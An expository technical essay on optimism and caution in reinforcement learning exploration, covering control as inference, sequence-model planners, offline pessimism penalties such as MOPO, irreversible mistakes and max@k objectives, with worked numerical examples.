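As λ approaches zero, the value becomes the ordinary expected return. As λ grows, it approaches the best possible return, which is the right target only if the best single result is what counts. Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate the value even when terrible outcomes are much more likely.

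| λ | Believed chance of winning the gamble | Value of the gamble | Value of the safe action | Real expected reward of the preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | 2.40 | 5.02 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 4.34 | 5.05 | 5 |
| 0.124 | 92% | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5 or 0 (a tie) |
| 0.2 | 98% | 6.63 | 5.10 | 0 |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 9.31 | 5.43 | 0 |

An agent that always takes the action with the higher value switches to the gamble at a λ of about 0.124, and its expected reward falls from 5 to 0. (In the full theory the agent picks actions at random, with probability proportional to e^(λU), so the switch is gradual.)

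At λ = 0.1 the agent believes it will win 88% of the time, which would make the gamble worth 7.6 on average, yet it still takes the safe action. The reason is that U equals the best result of a trade-off:

$$U_\lambda(a) = \max_{q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\right\}.$$

Here p is the true distribution of outcomes, q is any other distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. The agent can assume odds that differ from the true ones, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. At the switching point, assumed odds of 92% give an average of 8.5, and subtracting the penalty of 3.4 leaves 5.1. Levine similarly describes the agent as assuming it has limited control over the dynamics and incurring a penalty for using that control.

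Eysenbach and colleagues' corrected objective also has this form, but with log r in place of λr. The logarithm cancels the exponential, so their model's optimism does no harm.

The formula gives the untested action the same value as the gamble at every λ, because its first try looks exactly like the gamble to the agent. The agent prefers both actions to the safe one when λ is above 0.124 and rejects both when it is below. No setting of λ therefore makes the agent try the untested action but avoid the gamble. The two values differ only after the agent has tried the untested action.

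### Variance over unknowns and variance over chance

The formula can still help exploration, depending on what its average covers. *Tractable Optimism*, by Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, recasts optimistic exploration as risk-seeking control. It starts from UCRL2's joint search over policies and plausible models and, like RBMLE, replaces the limit on plausible models with a penalty. In this method, the same penalty applies to departures from the current model and from the previous policy.

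This makes optimal values much easier to calculate, because they now follow from a linear equation. The agent can estimate them without searching for the favourable model, by simulating trajectories under its current model and old policy and averaging e^(λ × return) over those trajectories.

Bhole and colleagues work with costs. In terms of rewards, if θ stands for the unknown parameters of the environment and J(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π under θ, their score for a policy is

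$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[e^{\lambda J(\pi,\theta)}\right] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_\theta[J(\pi,\theta)] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta[J(\pi,\theta)].$$

The variance term is an exploration bonus. It measures only the agent's uncertainty about its environment, because J already averages over chance outcomes. The gamble therefore gets no bonus if the agent knows its odds, while the untested action has a variance of 100. By the exact formula, the agent tries the untested action if λ exceeds 0.122.

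The average over simulated trajectories differs because each trajectory also contains random outcomes. If the current model describes the gamble correctly, the calculation is the one in the table above. The variance then comes from chance, and no amount of data reduces it. Bhole and colleagues derive the variance term only for unknown parameters and don't discuss this case, but their equations cover it.

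The proposal leaves open whether regret stays sublinear and how λ should change between episodes. The gamble shows that regret grows linearly for a constant λ above 0.124, because the agent settles on the gamble and loses 5 per round from then on. RBMLE avoids this because its penalty for a given misfit grows with the number of observations that contradict the model. The equivalent here would be to set λ for each action to w/N, where N is the number of times the action has been tried and w is a weight. The agent would then give up the gamble after about 8w tries. The proposal is an outline without experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how much this matters in practice.

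Long episodes reduce the problem. Suppose the agent chooses one action for an episode of ten rounds. The untested action returns 100 or -100, a variance of 10,000. Ten separate gambles have a variance of only 1,000, because wins and losses partly cancel. For any λ between about 0.012 and 0.124, the agent tries the untested action for an episode and still refuses the gamble. This requires the gamble's payoffs to be independent from round to round. If one coin flip at the start decides all ten payoffs, the gamble also returns 100 or -100, and long episodes no longer help.

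### Holding the odds fixed

Levine's own remedy is to forbid the agent to bend the odds. Among all distributions over trajectories, the agent considers only those that keep the true transition probabilities, and it looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the distribution given success. Since the transition terms are now the same on both sides of the comparison, they cancel, and the agent maximises

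$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where H is the entropy of the policy. The value of an action becomes its reward plus the plain average value of the next state. The gamble is worth 0 again at every λ. Statisticians call this variational inference: the agent settles for the best approximation within a restricted family. Here the approximation is better than the exact answer, because the exact answer assumes a power that the agent doesn't have.

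*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, November 2026) adds a second reason to prefer it. The paper compares how much data each version needs and illustrates the difference with a "jackpot" example. One action leads with a tiny probability q to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The other action guarantees a reward of ¼ per step.

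Suppose rewards count over an effective horizon H of 40 steps, λ is 0.5, and q is about 1 in 22,000. The jackpot action then has a true expected return of 0.0017. Exact inference assigns it a value of 19.0, compared with 9.75 for the sure income, and the jackpot would still rank higher at odds of one in two million. To learn what this agent should do, a learner needs a vast number of samples to find out whether such a rare event can happen at all.

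Liu proves that when λH is at least 32, any method that samples each action in each state at most e^(λH/2)/3 times can badly misestimate how often the agent should choose the jackpot action. In at least one of two possible environments, its estimate is off by 0.3 or more on average. At λH = 32, this holds for up to nearly 3 million samples of each action in each state. With the odds held fixed, the number of samples needed grows no faster than the cube of the horizon, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with λH up to 20, the estimate for the exact inference stayed far from the truth until the number of samples approached 1/q, while the fixed-odds estimate was within 0.1 after eight samples. These results assume that the learner knows the rewards and can sample any action in any state, so they address how many samples it takes to learn the odds but not exploration.

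The remedy makes exploration worse. An agent that averages over outcomes under its best model also averages over its ignorance, so it values the untested action at 0, the same as the gamble. It then explores only through the randomness that the entropy term encourages. At λ = 1, with the three actions valued at 5, 0 and 0, it tries the untested action about once in 150 rounds. It gambles equally often, and if the untested action turns out badly, it keeps gambling at about that rate forever. At λ = 3 it would gamble far less, but it would take about 3 million rounds to try the untested action.

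Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that control as inference with this kind of random choice has regret that grows linearly with time in some environments. They point to three methods, K-learning, VAPOR and EUBRL, that achieve sublinear regret by adding a term for the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The guarantee for K-learning and VAPOR holds on average over a prior distribution of environments, while EUBRL's holds with high probability in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Designers therefore had to remove the optimism about everything and then restore only the optimism about what the agent does not know.

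### Planners that complete a sequence

The same error reappeared when researchers began building planners from transformers. Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer, both from 2021, treat a stored history of states, actions and rewards as one sequence and learn to continue it, much as a language model continues text.

Trajectory Transformer plans with beam search, which language models use to find probable sentences. It extends several candidate sequences at a time, but keeps those with the highest predicted return instead of the most probable ones. Because it extends actions and their results in the same way, "take the gamble and win" is one of the candidates, and it has the highest predicted return. Decision Transformer has no search. The user gives it a target return, and it predicts the action that usually came before such a return. Villaflor and colleagues note that the usual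 target is the highest return in the data. In their example that is 10, which only the gamble can produce. Choosing this target is control as inference with λ pushed to infinity. A target of 6 would produce the safe action, but the user would have to know to choose it.

Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a small driving simulation. The agent's car follows another that is equally likely to brake hard at the last moment or speed away, with no warning. The agent earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. With the highest return as its target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked, and scored 28.5 on average. Lowering the target to the average return of the best controller in the data prevented the crashes and raised the score to 68.9, and hand-tuning the target raised it to 73.4. Trajectory Transformer drove safely but overcautiously with its default settings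 and scored 58.8. When its search was widened to include less probable sequences, its score rose to 67.3, but it crashed in about 8% of runs.

The proposed remedy, SPLT, learns one model of the agent's possible behaviours and another of the ways the world might respond. It simulates every combination of up to 16 behaviours and 16 responses, for a maximum of 256, and picks the behaviour whose worst outcome is best. SPLT scored 78.5 without crashing, almost the same as the best controller in the data.

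Separating the two models removes the error, but planning for the worst case also rules out risky actions that are better on average. Suppose an action yields a reward of 10 or 3 with equal chance. It averages 6.5, yet a worst-case planner rejects it because 3 is less than the safe action's 4. The planner would also never try the untested action. This does no harm when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't explore, as here, but it wouldn't suit an agent that has to gather its own data.

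The larger driving tests are much less clear. In the first, the agents drove through dense traffic in a simulated town they hadn't trained in. SPLT completed 96.3% of the routes, Decision Transformer 92.0% with the highest target and 96.0% with a tuned one, and Trajectory Transformer 89.0%. A conservative method that learns values and doesn't plan completed 99.0%. In a harder test with lane changes and motorways, Decision Transformer with the highest target had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than SPLT, 1.7 against 1.9. An agent that imitated the data without favouring any outcome had the most, 4.6 per kilometre. Unlike the simple simulation, where everything depends on one coin flip, these tests don't show that optimism about luck caused the crashes, because the differences are small and each method had only three training runs.

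### Goals an agent can reach reliably

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, worked out when it is safe to ask such a planner for a result. They assume unlimited data and an agent that copies the actions from past runs that achieved the goal. The agent can achieve the goal reliably if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1}) = p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},\ \text{goal achieved}).$$

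The equality requires that, once you know which actions the agent took, learning that it achieved the goal gives you no more information about how the environment responded. Levine's remedy imposes this equality on the planner's beliefs, while Paster and colleagues use it to choose the goals.

A return of 10 from the gamble fails the test because learning that the agent got 10 raises the probability of a win from one half to one. If the untested action in fact always returns 10, then a return of 10 from it passes, because the action alone determines the result. The test therefore separates luck from controllable improvement, but only for someone who already has data on the action.

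Returns usually fail the test, but average returns can pass it. The method that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, replaces one with the other in three steps:

1. A network sorts past runs into groups. It has to make the groups informative about the agent's actions and, at the same time, useless to a second network that tries to predict how the environment responded.
2. ESPER computes the average return of each group.
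3. It trains a policy as Decision Transformer does, but labels every run with its group's average and not with its own return.

In the example, the gamble's wins and losses would end up in one group with an average of 0, and the safe action would have an average of 5. A user who asks for the higher average, 5, would get the safe action.

The comparison used three tasks with deliberate randomness. In the gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others lose on average. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the data come from a policy that always plays there. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile and otherwise nothing. The best possible average reward is 1 in each task. CQL, the third method in the comparison, learns cautious estimates of average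 value from the same data.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | -0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score comes from copying lucky runs. If the user asks for a return of 1, a third of the matching runs are gambles that returned 1 by luck but average -2.5. Copying the matching runs therefore earns an average of ⅔ × 1 - ⅓ × 2.5, or about -0.17, however many runs there are. In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 250,000. The Connect Four figure is less certain because the paper's text gives Decision Transformer's best average as 0.2, a win rate of 60%, while its table gives 0.8. ESPER scores higher either way, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which figure is right.

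Paster and colleagues tested the theory more directly by training ESPER with many different settings on the gambling task. The versions whose groups contained information about the environment's responses performed worse. ESPER also needs a decent model of the environment, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. ESPER and SPLT both date from 2022 and concern the first generation of sequence planners. Their lasting contribution is the diagnosis, which doesn't depend on the size of the network or dataset.

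### Two reasons for a good surprise

An agent that is still learning can't check Paster and colleagues' condition for an action it has barely tried. What it observes is a surprise, a reward higher or lower than it expected. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split such a surprise into two parts:

$$r - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[r] = \underbrace{r - \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[r]}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[r]}_{\text{pessimism}}.$$

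An agent's surprise at a reward can be split into luck and earlier pessimism. Surprise, including any change in the rewards the agent expects later, has been proposed as a definition of happiness for an artificial agent, but the split is useful without that definition. Suppose an agent correctly expects an average of 0 from a gamble and gets 10. The surprise is 10, and all of it is luck. If the agent expects 0 from an untested action whose true average is 10, and gets 10, the surprise is again 10, but all of it comes from earlier pessimism. Only the second surprise is a reason to change what the agent does.

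The agent can't tell from one surprise whether it was luck or pessimism, because separating the two requires the true expectation, which it doesn't know. Repeated surprises let it tell them apart, because luck averages out to zero and pessimism persists until the agent corrects its estimate. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its environment has an average surprise of zero.

Misplaced optimism therefore disappoints the agent repeatedly, whereas optimism about the untested action can disappoint it only once. An agent that believes it wins the gamble 92% of the time expects 8.5 per try but earns 0 on average, and this shortfall continues until the agent changes its belief.

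An agent that is never surprised can still be wrong. In one example, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to reach a state that gives a reward of 2 on every later step. A slightly pessimistic agent stays and is never surprised. A slightly optimistic agent moves, losing 1 at first and then gaining 2 per step.

### Optimism about actions and about outcomes

Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, draw a line that might seem to settle the matter. An action optimist assumes that it will choose the best available action from now on, and averages over what may follow. An outcome optimist assumes that the best possible result will follow as well. With γ as the discount factor, the two value a state as

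$$V_{\text{action}}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V_{\text{outcome}}(s) = \max_{a,\,s'} \left[r+\gamma V(s')\right].$$

The first is standard in reinforcement learning, and reasonable, because the agent does control its actions. (Their paper's formula has an extra γ in front of the sum, which makes no difference to the distinction.)

To model problem gambling in people, Broekens and Baarslag simulated 5,000 learners of each type in a small maze with two exits. One exit always gave a reward of 0.2. The other gave -0.2 nine times out of ten and 0.8 the tenth time, an average of -0.1. Realistic learners and action optimists kept to the first exit. Outcome optimists gradually switched to the second and stayed with it. Adding another alternative or a penalty just before the gamble only delayed the switch. The simulation shows that this one change to the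 learning rule is enough to produce the habit, but it can't show why people gamble.

They also tried a milder outcome optimist that weights each outcome's probability by e raised to its value, which is the tilt from control as inference with λ = 1. This learner gambled only when the gap between the win and the loss was large, as the formula predicts. With payoffs of 0.8 and -0.2, the tilt raises the believed chance of winning from 10% to 23%, and the gamble seems worth about 0.03, still less than 0.2. With payoffs of 17 and -2, the real average is again -0.1, but the believed chance of winning is almost 100%. A fixed tilt can therefore look harmless in tests with small stakes and fail when the stakes rise.

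An action optimist, like a certainty-equivalent agent, never leaves the safe action unless it also plans ahead for what it would learn from a trial. UCRL2 and H-UCRL are outcome optimists by this definition, since both choose favourable next states. But they may choose only within a margin of error that shrinks with data, while the simulated gamblers could choose any outcome they had ever seen, however often it had failed to happen.

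## The case for caution

H-UCRL and SOMBRL treat the margin of error in a prediction as a reason to try an action. A cautious agent instead subtracts that margin from the action's estimated value. If it estimates that an unfamiliar action is worth 8, give or take 4, it values the action at 4 and prefers a familiar one worth 5. An optimistic agent would value the unfamiliar action at 12. Three arguments support subtracting the margin: the highest of many estimates is usually too high, an agent that can't gather new data can't discover its errors, and some mistakes are permanent.

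### The highest estimate is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) starts with three options that are all worth zero. Each option's estimate is unbiased, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets zero, because that option's error is usually positive. The average disappointment grows to about 2.0 with 30 options and 3.2 with a thousand. A planner that compares hundreds of action sequences at every step has the same problem, although the effect is smaller than it would be with independent errors, because similar sequences have similar errors.

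The disappointment shrinks when the true values are far apart, because the best option then usually wins on merit. (Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct their published figures for this case after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern survived.)

The luck here is in the agent's estimates, not the outcomes. The curse affects even a choice among machines that each pay a fixed amount, as long as the agent has to guess the amounts. It doesn't arise with the gamble that pays 10 or -10 if the agent knows the odds, because its estimate then has no error.

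When an agent estimates values from only a few random results, lucky outcomes can make its estimates too high. Suppose it tries 30 gambles four times each, and each gamble is equally likely to win or lose 10. There is an 86% chance that at least one gamble wins all four times, and an agent that trusts its averages will then value that gamble at 10 when it is worth 0.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If true values are typically around m with a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate x has an error with a standard deviation of σ, then with normal distributions the adjusted value is

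$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

If m = 5 and τ = 2, an estimate of 11 with an error of 2 comes down to 8, while an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 comes down to 9. The agent should choose the second action, even though the first has the higher raw estimate. If m and τ are right, the adjusted value of whichever action the agent picks is correct on average, so the expected disappointment is zero.

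This case for caution is narrower than it first appears. The adjustment pulls estimates towards the typical value, so it raises an estimate of 1, with an error of 2, to 3, whereas a penalty for uncertainty would lower the estimate further. If all the errors are the same size, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, and the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. Optimism can also still be defended even if all of this is true. UCB1's scores are deliberately too high, so disappointing results are an expected part of gathering information. This defence holds only if the agent uses the information afterwards.

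### Errors that no new data will correct

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience, as Dreamer 4 did. If its model overestimates an action that the data don't cover, the policy adopts the action and nothing corrects the mistake. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore train the policy inside the model with a penalised reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

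where u estimates the model's error for that state and action. This is SOMBRL's formula with the sign reversed, and the proof is a mirror image too. SOMBRL's bonus is large enough that a policy's score is never below its true return. If u really does bound the model's error and λ is large enough, MOPO's penalty ensures that the score is never above it. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies

$$J(p^*,\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\left[J(p^*,\pi) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi)\right],$$

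where U(π) is the total of u, with later steps discounted, that policy π meets in the model. Suppose λ is 2. A policy with a true return of 100 and a total uncertainty of 5 guarantees only 80, while a policy with a return of 90 and an uncertainty of 1 guarantees 86. The agent is therefore certain to get at least 86, but may miss the policy worth 100.

MOPO can depart from the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated two-legged robot learning to run and changed the reward so that the robot had to jump. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. The same method without a penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. On a second task, in which a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, the unpenalised version scored 14 and MOPO scored 2,531. MOPO also beat the unpenalised version on 11 of 12 standard datasets.

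In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, which is meant to cover both randomness in the outcomes and the model's lack of knowledge. MOPO can therefore penalize an action just because its outcomes are random, which is the opposite mistake to rewarding luck. Suppose an action yields a reward of 16 or -4 with equal chance, for an average of 6, and the agent has enough data to be certain of those odds. If u is the standard deviation of the reward, any λ above 0.11 makes the agent prefer the safe action, which averages 5, so it loses an average of 1 per round.

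According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), penalties of this kind are still the usual remedy but work badly when the agent misjudges its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO, which uses such a penalty, to train policies for real robots.

The main challenge comes from researchers who think the penalty gives up too much potential reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a two-armed bandit. The recorded data cover only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chooses that arm, however good the other one is. The paper's agent, NEUBAY, has no penalty. It trains on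 many plausible models, remembers the episode so far, and maximises its average return over the models. In deployment it tries the unknown arm briefly and then keeps whichever is better, so it loses a little reward if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

On 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, scored so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert's, MOPO averaged 70.3 and NEUBAY 80.1. *VIPO* (2025), a penalised method that also uses inconsistencies in its value estimates to train the model, had the best score, 83.6. Ni and colleagues then added penalties to NEUBAY. Its average barely changed with a penalty weight of 0.2, at 80.4, but fell to 73.1 with a weight of 1 and 57.4 with a weight of 5.

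The averages hide large differences between datasets. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with poor-quality behaviour and on 5 of the 7 with decent behaviour and moderately varied data. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 where the behaviour was decent but the data covered little else. On one of those, a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised its score from 54 to 106. This makes sense because an agent loses little by staying near the data when the recorded behaviour is already good, and a model trained on a narrow range of behaviour is unreliable outside it.

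Methods without an uncertainty penalty still include some safeguards. NEUBAY stops an imagined trajectory as soon as the model's uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, call their method "pessimism-free", but it penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy and limits how much each update can change the policy.

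The agent's task after training also matters. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that learn offline and then continue learning in the real environment. The policy that had minimised uncertainty did best when the task stayed the same, but the policy that had only maximised predicted return did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings. The paper calls the second policy optimistic, but it ignores uncertainty and has no bonus, so the result is stronger evidence against penalties on new tasks than for bonuses.

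*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty to the score, whereas MOPO subtracts it. Its simulated robot arm has to learn what its user wants from comparisons between pairs of the arm's own movements. The arm plans with this uncertainty bonus only while it can still ask for comparisons, then switches to a learned policy that doesn't use the bonus.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

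Even an agent that can learn from its mistakes has to survive them. In the example with three actions, a bad first try of the untested action lost 15 compared with the safe action, and the agent then went back to the safe action. Suppose instead that a bad result ends the game. Trying the action first now earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10n) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 5n - 5,$$

which is less than the safe action's 5n however many rounds there are. With 100 rounds, the trial used to be worthwhile if the chance of a good result was above 2.9%. Now the chance has to be above 50.5%.

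The regret argument for optimism fails here because the loss from a single error can grow with time. An agent that takes the safe action for k rounds before trying the untested one loses 5k if the untested action is good and more than 5(n - k) if it is bad. These losses add up to more than 5n, so no choice of k keeps both small. UCRL2's guarantee avoids this problem by requiring a finite diameter, which means the agent can always return to earlier states.

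Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even a much weaker guarantee is dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually acts as well as anything could from its current situation. Past losses don't count. They prove that such an agent must keep trying everything:

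1. Take any course of action that the agent could carry out again and again, and suppose it stops after a certain number of attempts.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but gives the maximum reward for ever after one more attempt.
3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without making the attempt. If it never does, it is permanently suboptimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

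The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had them would have no reason to explore. Suppose that one course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, and that opportunities for it keep arising. The agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 0.7%, and over infinite time it is zero unless the opportunities disappear. Cohen and colleagues call that disappearance incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

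The theorem gives no timescale, and it applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent considers a finite list of candidate environments. It need not try everything, because the list can leave out environments where one more attempt leads to extremely high reward. If the list includes such an environment, though, an optimistic agent will test it early, since no other candidate has a higher predicted reward.

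An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can decide to stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent never does. The agent may be wrong, but Cohen and colleagues think that stopping is reasonable in a dangerous world.

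They also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot for a flying task. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and it protects the agent only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disaster.

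### How an average can hide a fall

A planner can also lead an agent into a known danger because its model represents chance badly. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies a world model that compresses each camera image into a code and predicts a single next code. The model is trained to minimise squared error, so when several outcomes are possible, it predicts their average. For an agent on thin ice, this average lies between crossing and falling through, so the predictions the planner uses never include a fall.

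In their example, the direct route across the ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and loses the whole 50-step episode. The expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so a detour of 20 steps is better. Their method, Contingent Latent Planning, keeps the world model and changes how the planner scores a plan:

1. A second network turns each single prediction into random samples, and the planner simulates eight futures for every plan.
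2. A learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal scores each future. The estimate depends on direction: falling in takes one step, but because no recorded episode gets out again, training pushes the estimated time out of the hole very high.
3. The planner averages the eight scores. It also lets the later part of a plan depend on what the agent will have observed by then, so it can value a detour to check which of two doors is locked.

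Across nine simulated tasks, seven of them with irreversible accidents, the method succeeded 66.8% of the time, against 45.4% for the world model's original planner. It was best or joint best on all six navigation and reaching tasks but did badly on the three that involve moving objects. When a block had to go around a pit, the method succeeded 13.5% of the time, while the original planner pushed it straight across and succeeded 37.5% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the planner looks too few steps ahead to complete the safe route.

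On four tasks that the planner could solve almost perfectly without the hazard, the original scoring succeeded 55.4% of the time. Adding sampled futures alone raised this to 61.9%, adding the time estimate alone raised it to 67.9%, and adding both raised it to 88.9%. Predicting a fall helps little if a fallen agent near the goal still gets a good score. Extra computation didn't explain the gain, because a planner with one predicted future still trailed by 12 to 26 points with equal search time.

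This caution does not require pessimism, because the planner weights each outcome by its probability. If the ice broke less than a quarter of the time, crossing would be the better plan, and a planner with accurate estimates would choose it. Across the nine tasks, a version that concentrated on the worst sampled futures succeeded 58.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise similar version that averaged them. The agent can predict the danger only because its training data contain falls, so the method does not help with risks that no one has recorded.

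### What a cautious agent never finds out

Optimists reply that a penalty makes the trap of certainty equivalence worse. A certainty-equivalent agent neglects a good action only if it underestimates it, but a cautious agent can neglect one even when its estimate is correct. The agent described at the start of this section takes an action worth 5 over an unfamiliar one it estimates at 8. If that estimate is right, the agent loses 3 in every round, and the penalty never shrinks because the agent never tries the unfamiliar action. A penalty would also have given the greedy planner on the pendulum task another reason to leave the motor off.

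Cohen and colleagues take this seriously. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous and would never know.

The reply is strong when a failed trial does little harm, as on the pendulum, but weak when failure could leave the agent unable to try again. Between those extremes, the agent may be able to get the information with less risk by learning from a mentor, practising in a simulator, or taking only actions from which it can probably return.

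### Optimism in training, pessimism in the final choice

An agent can also use both attitudes for different purposes. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, want policies that still work under the worst conditions, such as a car that brakes safely on any road surface. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, extends H-UCRL with an imaginary opponent, the adversary, which chooses the conditions. For an agent policy π and an adversary policy ν, the algorithm computes the highest return that any plausible model allows, J⁺, and the lowest, J⁻. In each episode it chooses

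$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu} J^{+}(\pi,\nu), \qquad \nu_t = \arg\min_{\nu} J^{-}(\pi_t,\nu).$$

The agent chooses its policy using an optimistic estimate of performance, J⁺. The adversary then chooses the conditions that would hurt that policy most according to a pessimistic estimate, J⁻. Both policies run in the real environment, and the new data narrow the gap between the two estimates. After the last episode, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest J⁻ out of all those it has tried.

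Suppose one braking policy would score between 40 and 90 under the worst conditions, depending on which plausible model is correct, and another would score between 60 and 70. During training, the agent tries the first because it might score 90. If training ended with those ranges unchanged, the algorithm would return the second because it would score at least 60.

With suitable Gaussian process models, RH-UCRL has sublinear regret relative to the policy that performs best under worst-case conditions, although the bound grows exponentially with episode length, as H-UCRL's does. In a pendulum swing-up task, an agent that didn't explore never learned to swing the pendulum up. H-UCRL learned the task but got much worse as the disturbances grew stronger, while RH-UCRL held up better. When the task was to balance an upright pendulum, only RH-UCRL found a policy that withstood the worst adversary.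 A version with the same optimistic agent but an adversary that didn't explore learned to balance in training, then failed against the worst adversary. No method had the best average return on every task.

RH-UCRL doesn't solve permanent mistakes, because it assumes that the system returns to a known starting state after every episode. It also has to actually apply the adversary's disturbances during training. The car would therefore have to train on a test track or in a simulator, where a failed stop does no lasting harm.

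## When a lucky outcome is worth pursuing

The gamble that returns 10 or -10 is a bad choice because the agent takes the losses as well as the wins. In some tasks, though, one success is enough. A mathematician who tries a thousand proofs needs only one that is correct, and a chemist who finds a useful molecule can make it again. If failures do little harm and the agent can keep its best result, a high reward is worth pursuing even when it is rare.

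### Counting only the best attempt

For such tasks the expected return is the wrong target. Researchers replace it with the expected maximum of k attempts, which they call max@k:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_k)\right],$$

where Rᵢ is the return of attempt i. With k tries at the gamble, the chance of at least one 10 is 1 - 0.5ᵏ, so the expected best result is 10 - 20 × 0.5ᵏ.

| Tries | Safe action every time | Gamble every time | Safe action once, then gambles | Untested action every time |
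|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.88 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 0 |

Gambling becomes better than repeating the safe action once the agent has three tries. Taking the safe action once, as a fallback, and gambling with the remaining tries is better still. If every loss counted against the agent, four gambles would earn 0 on average, compared with 20 for four safe tries.

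The new objective also reverses the usual advice about repeating an action. After one failure, the gamble is still worth another try, but the untested action is not. An agent that already has a 6 gains 2 on average from one more gamble, no matter how many it has lost, so it should stop only if the penalty for each attempt is more than 2.

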